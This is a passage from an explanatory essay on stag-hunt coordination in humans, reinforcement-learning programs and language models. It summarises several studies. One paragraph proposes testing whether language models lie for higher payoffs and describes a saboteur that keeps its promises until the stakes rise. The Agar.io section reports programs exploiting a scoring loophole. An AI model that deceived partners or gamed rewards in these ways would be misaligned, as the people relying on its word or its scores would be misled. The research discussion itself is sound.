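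A saboteur gains from a false promise because, under the shared payoff, luring a partner into a lone strike moves 2 points from the team to an opponent. A promise therefore can't reassure a player who suspects sabotage, however often the teammate repeats it. The player can only estimate how common saboteurs are. In the four-player game, if every honest teammate keeps their word and each of the three others has the same independent chance of being a saboteur, hunting stag is worthwhile as long as that chance is below about one third. When a teammate first breaks a promise, the player's trust in that teammate should fall much more than their trust in the others.

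### Evidence that would settle when to trust talk

An experiment could isolate Aumann's reason for distrust by changing what a liar gains and keeping the rest of the game as similar as possible:

| a | b | d | c | p* | Gain from a false promise that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 110 | 100 | 70 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 120 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 120 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0.75 | −10 |

The payoff for joint success is the same in all three games, as is the payoff for joint safety. If Aumann is right, promises should raise coordination in the last game and leave it unchanged in the first. If Farrell and Rabin are right, promises should raise it in all three, at least when senders speak before they choose. Each game also needs a version without messages, because the payoff from a failed lone attempt differs between games, and that difference alone affects play.

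The experimenters should let one student speak in half of the pairs and both students speak in the other half, with the same students and the same kind of message. This comparison would explain much of the gap between Barcelona and Manchester. The experimenters should also ask listeners to estimate p before and after the message and pay them for accuracy. A listener may ignore a promise because it did not change the estimate, or because the new estimate is still below p*, and the experimenters can't tell which from choices alone.

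The gaps are larger for language models. In all three studies the safe move had the same payoff whatever the others did, so nobody has yet seen in this game whether models lie to get a higher payoff or whether other models expect them to. Tests with Aumann's payoffs and the strongest current models would show that. The visibility experiment needs four prompts instead of two, so that the description of what is hidden and the question about safety vary separately. The study of altered reports still needs a condition with false reports and unchanged moves. A saboteur that always lies is easy to catch after one round. One that kept its promises until the stakes were high would be more dangerous, and a team would have to face one to learn how far it can trust a good record.

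## What learning programs do in multi-agent games

The language models in the experiments on talk read the rules before they chose, but many game-playing programs start with only a score. In reinforcement learning, a program tries moves and becomes slightly more likely to repeat those that earned higher rewards. When two programs learn side by side, the reward for joining depends on how often the partner joins, and an untrained partner moves more or less at random.

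Suppose the payoffs are a = 4, b = 3, d = 1 and c = −10, which put p* at about 0.92. While each program makes the coordinated move half the time, that move averages −3 points and the safe move averages 2. Both programs therefore learn to make the coordinated move less often, which makes it a worse choice for the other. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, describe the same spiral, in which a learner that is slightly unsure of its partner plays safe and so gives the partner more reason to play safe too.

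### How often learners find the joint move

Policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning, adjusts the probability of each move in whichever direction raises the average reward. In a stag hunt, if the partner currently joins with probability q, the adjustment to a program's own probability of joining is proportional to

(q − p*) × ((a − b) + (d − c))

So the program joins more often when q is above p* and less often when it is below. It acts as if it were weighing the odds, although it never calculates p* or q. The second factor is the optimization premium from the experiments with people, so programs also learn faster when a mistake loses more points.

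Tang and colleagues proved a ceiling on how often this process reaches the coordinated equilibrium. They assume that each program's starting probability of joining is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They also assume that a − b, the gain from joining a joiner, is a fraction ε of d − c, the loss from joining alone, with ε between 0 and 1. The chance of ending at the joint move is then at most

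(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²)

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −10, the gain is 1 and the loss is 11, so ε is 1/11 and the ceiling is 23/144, or about 0.16.

The expression equals 1 − p*², where p*² is the chance that both programs start below p*. When they do, each lowers the other's probability of making the joint move until neither makes it. The ceiling is generous because it counts every other start as a possible success, even when one program is barely above p* and the other is far below it. If both programs follow the gradient exactly, in equally small steps, they reach the joint move only when their starting probabilities average more than p*, because the program further from p* pulls the other to its side. When p* is at least one half, the chance of this is 2(1 − p*)².

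| Payoffs (a, b, d, c) | p* | Ceiling from the theorem | Chance with small, exact steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 0 (running example) | 0.40 | does not apply | 68% |
| 5, 3, 3, 0 (safe gain 3) | 0.60 | 64% | 32% |
| 4, 3, 1, −5 | 0.86 | 27% | 4% |
| 4, 3, 1, −10 | 0.92 | 16% | 1.4% |
| 4, 3, 1, −100 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.02% |

The theorem does not cover the running example, where the gain from joining is larger than the loss. It also concerns programs that start at random, so it does not cover a pair that already tends to join, as a human team would after a season together.

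Tang and colleagues also ran a widely used version of policy gradient on the last kind of game in the table, with c set at −5, −20, −50 and −100. The programs rarely found the joint move, and they found it less often as c fell.

### Training on the wrong payoffs

One remedy is to restart with new programs until a pair learns the joint move, but the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. Tang and colleagues change the payoffs instead. They draw several random sets of payoffs, train a new pair of programs on each set, test every pair in the real game, and keep the pair that scores highest. If each of the four payoffs is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, at least one of N pairs will learn the joint move with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N, which is 99.4% for ten pairs. When c is −100, ten ordinary restarts would succeed at most 18% of the time.

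The programs in this method still learn whichever move has the better odds, but in many of the random games that move is joining. The person running the training then chooses among the trained pairs by payoff dominance, which they can do only because they control both programs.

Monster-Hunt is one of two test games played on a five-by-five grid. A monster walks towards whichever player is nearer, and two apples stay where they are. An apple is worth 2 points. A player who meets the monster alone loses 2, and if both players catch it together, each gets 5. The monster is the stag and the apples are the hares, but "choosing stag" means arriving on the same square at the same moment. Six other training methods, including plain policy gradient and policy gradient with a shared reward, settled on strategies that scored much lower.

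Under some of the random rewards, a joint catch was worth 5, apples were worth nothing, and meeting the monster alone carried no penalty or earned 2. A program trained on those rewards was therefore not penalized for approaching the monster. Some pairs learned to stand together on one square and wait for it. Others learned to meet first and then go after it together, which scores higher. When the pairs trained further under the real rewards, the method always ended with the second strategy.

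In Escalation, one square of the grid lights up. If both players step on it, each gets 1 point and a neighboring square lights up next. If only one does, that player loses 0.9 points for every step the pair has taken together. The coordinated move is to take one more step, which becomes riskier with each success. Counting only the next step, p* is 0.47 after one joint step, 0.82 after five and 0.90 after ten. Stopping together after any number of steps is an equilibrium. Programs that trained with no penalty learned to keep going, and they got the best result in the game with the penalty without further training.

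A human squad could copy the idea in practice by running drills in which the safe objective is worth nothing and a failed joint attack carries no penalty, then restoring the real scoring. None of these studies tested this with people, who might play differently because they would know it was only a drill.

### Alliances in Agar.io

The third game is a version of Agar.io, an online game in which each player controls cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two programs share a dish with small computer-controlled cells that run away when a player approaches. Chasing these cells alone is safe but slow, because they move faster than the player. Surrounding them with a second player works better, but the two players have to stay close together, and the larger player can then eat the smaller one for a big immediate reward.

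This is a stag hunt in which the smaller player has the usual reason to stay away, which is fear. The larger player can also gain by betraying its partner, as in a prisoner's dilemma, at least until it has to hunt alone for the rest of the match.

Under the standard scoring, a player who loses mass loses the same number of points. In ordinary training, the programs first learned to hunt and sometimes cooperated. Then one program would attack the other by accident and receive the large reward, so attacking became more common. Eventually both programs stayed apart and hunted alone. A single accident was enough to start this change, so the alliance could collapse without either program planning a betrayal.

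Training with randomized rewards reliably led to cooperation, and the best set of rewards gave both players the same reward. After further training under the real scoring, players averaged 4.3 points each, compared with 3.8 for the best pair from many ordinary training runs and 2.8 for a method that rewards exploration. The improvement over ordinary training is modest because those runs sometimes led to cooperation too.

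The difference was much larger when Tang and colleagues removed the penalty for losing mass. The randomized method reached 8.9 points, while the other two reached about 3.3 and never cooperated. But much of that score came from a loophole. A player that ate part of its partner gained points and the partner lost none, so the programs learned to feed themselves to each other in turn. This shows cooperation between competitors, but we can learn little from it about alliances in a contest where one side loses something when the other gains.

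The researchers also trained a program with a mix of partners, so that it had to work out during play which kind it had met. Halfway through some matches, they replaced a cooperative partner with an aggressive one. The program then averaged 0.7 points in the second half, compared with 0.8 for a program trained only to compete and −0.2 for one trained only to cooperate. When the partner changed from aggressive to cooperative, it averaged 2.5, compared with 1.1 for the competitive program and 3.6 for the cooperative one. In Monster-Hunt, a program trained in the same way made about 21 joint catches per match with a new partner that wanted to hunt together, and fewer than 3 with one that only ate apples. It met the monster alone at most about twice a match with any test partner.

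Of the results in these studies, this one most directly supports weighing the odds, because the same program joins or holds back depending on what its partner does. Adapting this way requires a match long enough to observe the partner, and Tang and colleagues note that it can't work when there is only one choice to make.

### Sharing rewards and giving them away

Peysakhovich and Lerer had tried another remedy in 2017, scoring a program partly on its partner's reward. In their basic game, a joint hunt earns each player 2 points, foraging always earns 1, and hunting alone earns less. Weighting both rewards equally halves p*, as explained under the shared payoff. For example, when hunting alone loses 5 points, p* falls from 0.86 to 0.43.

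"Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones" (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2018) proves that the range of starting beliefs that lead to the joint hunt grows as either player puts more weight on the other's reward. If the weight is large enough, only one player needs to do this. That player hunts more readily, which makes hunting worthwhile for its partner even if the partner cares only about its own reward, and both end up with more. A program can therefore earn a higher reward by training on a score that also counts its partner's reward. In the paper's two-player experiments, changing one program's score worked almost as well as changing both.

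Larger groups were harder to move toward coordination. When five programs formed a star, with the center program playing all the others and the others playing only it, changing the center program's score made the joint hunt much more likely. When all five played one another, a single program had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's return, coordination stayed poor even when all five programs took account of the group's rewards. Effort ranged from 0 to 5, so if the programs start by choosing evenly at random, a player who tries the highest effort finds all four others doing the same only about once in 1,300 rounds. Students in van Huyck's large groups also coordinated poorly, although most of them began with fairly high efforts.

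Besides p*, it matters how easily the programs can succeed by chance. In one grid game, players could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured and gave both players 2. Having one program that also valued its partner's points was often enough for both to learn to wait. Even careless players sometimes find a mature plant, so the partner could learn by accident that waiting earns more. One such program helped little in a game where a stag chased the nearest player, because that player usually met it alone. When the stag ran away, the programs never learned to hunt it, because they were unlikely to reach it at the same time while still exploring.

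OpenAI Five, the OpenAI system that beat the reigning world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in 2019, used the same idea under the name "team spirit". This setting controlled how much of each program's reward came from its own results and how much from the team's average. OpenAI raised it during training until the reward was fully shared. Peysakhovich and Lerer give a reason not to share rewards fully from the start, which is that a program has more difficulty learning which of its own moves helped when its reward depends on what several others did. The victory shows that programs with shared rewards can coordinate at a very high level, but not how much team spirit contributed.

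Peysakhovich and Lerer also describe two limits to having a program value its partner's reward. In a game that isn't a stag hunt, a selfish partner can exploit such a program. And if the partner can't learn to join the coordinated move, the program does better by valuing only its own reward.

Programs can be scored on each other's rewards only if someone controls the scoring. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) kept each program maximizing its own reward but let it give part of that reward to the other. They used the same basic game, with a lone hunter losing 2, 6 or 10 points, so p* was 0.75, 0.875 or 0.92. Gifting made the programs more likely to end up hunting together.

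The programs stop giving gifts by the end of learning. Giving always lowers the giver's payoff, so a program does better to make the same move without the gift. Wang and colleagues proved that nobody gives anything at any equilibrium in which players don't randomize, so the option to give leaves the original equilibria unchanged. In their single-round game, a gift arrives whatever the receiver does, so it can't raise the payoff of hunting relative to foraging. This conflicts with their explanation that early gifts help by reducing the risk of hunting. Any benefit must come from changing the path the programs take while they learn.

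### Slower and more cautious learners

These remedies date from 2017 to 2021, when researchers usually trained small programs from scratch for each game. Two studies from 2026 look at how a program learns rather than what it learns from.

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two players who don't know the payoffs. The more a move has earned a player so far, the more likely that player is to repeat it. When the players learned as fast as possible, they settled on the stag only half the time, even when it was worth four times as much as the hare (p* = 0.25). A player who knew these payoffs and expected a partner to choose at random would hunt the stag, but the simulated players don't compare the two moves. Hunting the hare always earns something, so each hare makes the next one more likely, while two players choosing at random hunt the stag together only one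 time in four.

When both players learned at a tenth of the speed, they settled on the stag about 90% of the time, because they had more chances to hunt together by luck before their habits formed. It also helped if each player mistakenly made the opposite of the intended move 20% to 30% of the time. But if the mistakes continue, two players who both intend to hunt the stag and each err a quarter of the time will hunt it together only 56% of the time.

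Risk aversion raises p*, the confidence in a partner that a player needs before hunting the stag is worthwhile. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of programs that allow for a partner behaving worse than expected. In their stag hunt, on a nine-by-nine grid, a joint hunt earns 4 points, a hare always earns 2 and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. For a player who cares only about average points, p* is one half. Under a standard risk formula used in the paper, a player who would accept a certain 1.13 points in place of a coin flip between 0 and 4 needs to be about 73% sure that the partner will hunt the stag.

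The more risk-averse pairs settled on hares, with team returns near 20, while the less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt the stag and reached nearly 60. The researchers then made one partner repeat a fixed action some of the time. The more risk-averse programs kept most of their return, while the others lost a large part of theirs. But these losses are relative to each program's own undisturbed return, so a pair that starts near 60 can lose almost two thirds of its return and still match a pair that stays near 20.

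Caution looked better in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Risk-averse pairs did about as well as the others when there were no disturbances. When the partner was disturbed 30% of the time, moderately cautious programs kept 60% to 80% of their return, while less cautious ones kept under 40%. Both results are consistent with players allowing for the worst a partner might do. Such caution loses a player little when the game has no separate safe prize, but a lot when it means giving up the stag for a hare.

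### Language models that cannot talk

A language model is already trained when it starts playing a stag hunt, so it can aim for the best joint outcome from the first round. It is hard to tell from the published results whether it does.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games in April. Two of the games were stag hunts, with payoffs (a, b, d, c) of 4, 3, 2, 0 and 5, 4, 3, 0, which give a p* of 0.67 and 0.75. Each pair played ten rounds without exchanging messages, and the prompts labeled the moves with neutral letters. The models' "coordination rate" ranged from 62% to 85%.

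That figure is the share of rounds in which the two players made the same choice. Two hare hunters count as fully coordinated, so it doesn't measure how often the models chose stag. It also combines the stag hunts with four other games, including a zero-sum game in which one player wants the choices to differ. The nine most capable models played only against fixed scripts, once each. Affonso has published the full data, so someone could calculate how often the models chose stag.

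The study's cooperation rates, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, come from prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, so a model with a low rate might still cooperate in a stag hunt.

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, gave older open models 15 positions from a grid game and told them how far each hunter was from the stag and from the nearest hare. The stag was worth 5 points to two hunters and a hare was worth 1. Mixtral 8x22B chose the hare 63% of the time. Its choices and those of Llama 3.1 70B matched the judgments of game theory experts fairly well, and much better than the choices of 30 human participants did. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose the stag almost everywhere. In the paper's printed example, adding the sentence "You are risk averse" changes the answer from stag to hare for the same position.

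In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played a stag hunt that succeeded only if all ten joined. Each hunter received 20 if the hunt succeeded and nothing if it failed, while choosing the hare gave 12. The safe payoff is 0.6 of the prize, which is above the cut-offs of all four theories in the section on team size, so the hare is the better choice under each of them. If the other nine decide independently, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if each is at least about 94% likely to join.

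The model copies mostly hunted the stag. Over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting for slightly less, ten copies that always hunted the stag would earn 2,566 points together, and ten that always hunted the hare would earn 1,540. The groups averaged 2,082 when no copy could see the others' individual choices and 2,408 when each could see all of them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Which copies could observe which also made no significant difference. After each round, every copy was already told whether the hunt had succeeded and how many had chosen the hare, which is nearly all that matters when a single hare hunter makes the hunt fail. By contrast, in a game where each player contributes to a common pot, seeing more of the others lowered the group's earnings, apparently because the copies imitated low contributions.

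The groups may have succeeded partly because the prompt said that everyone earns far more by coordinating on the stag. It may also have helped that the copies shared the same habits and played 20 rounds together. Without messages, the four different models in Madmoun and Lahlou's hunt never chose the stag, although the safe payoff was only 0.3 of the prize. The payoffs alone are therefore a poor guide to what a group of language models will do, and testing the same models with the same wording is a better one.

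### Playing with and against trained programs

Programs often stop learning once training ends, which makes their records unusually informative. If a program has joined 18 of 20 comparable calls, mood or form won't affect whether it joins the next one. The drawback is that if a program always plays safe, its partner can't get it to cooperate by making the coordinated move alone for a few rounds, unless the program was trained to adjust to its partner during the match, like the one in Agar.io.

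A program may also join a coordinated move only in the way its training partners did. Justus and Baber describe playing Overcooked with a program trained with copies of itself. It moved so rigidly that people spent their effort avoiding collisions instead of cooperating. A teammate who wants to attack with such a program has to learn its route and timing. A high success rate between copies doesn't show that the program will work well with a person.

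It helps a team facing trained programs to know what rewards they were trained on. If the programs shared one reward, the team should prepare for joint attacks even where a lone attacker would lose a great deal. If each learned from its own reward, joint attacks are less likely at a high p*, and an alliance between rivals may end as soon as one can gain by attacking the other. The team can't tell which rewards were used from the on-screen score, because designers often train programs on different rewards.

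The hunting strategies don't carry over to a match against an opponent who responds, because the monster follows one rule, the apples never move, and the stag gains nothing by escaping. A pair trained on such targets learns to attack whenever it can, and in the example with the defender, that strategy earns nothing once the defender guards every time. Training against opponents that also learn would discourage constant attacking. But two programs that randomize separately would still be limited to the team-maxmin value, so to do better they also need a shared signal that the opponent can't see.
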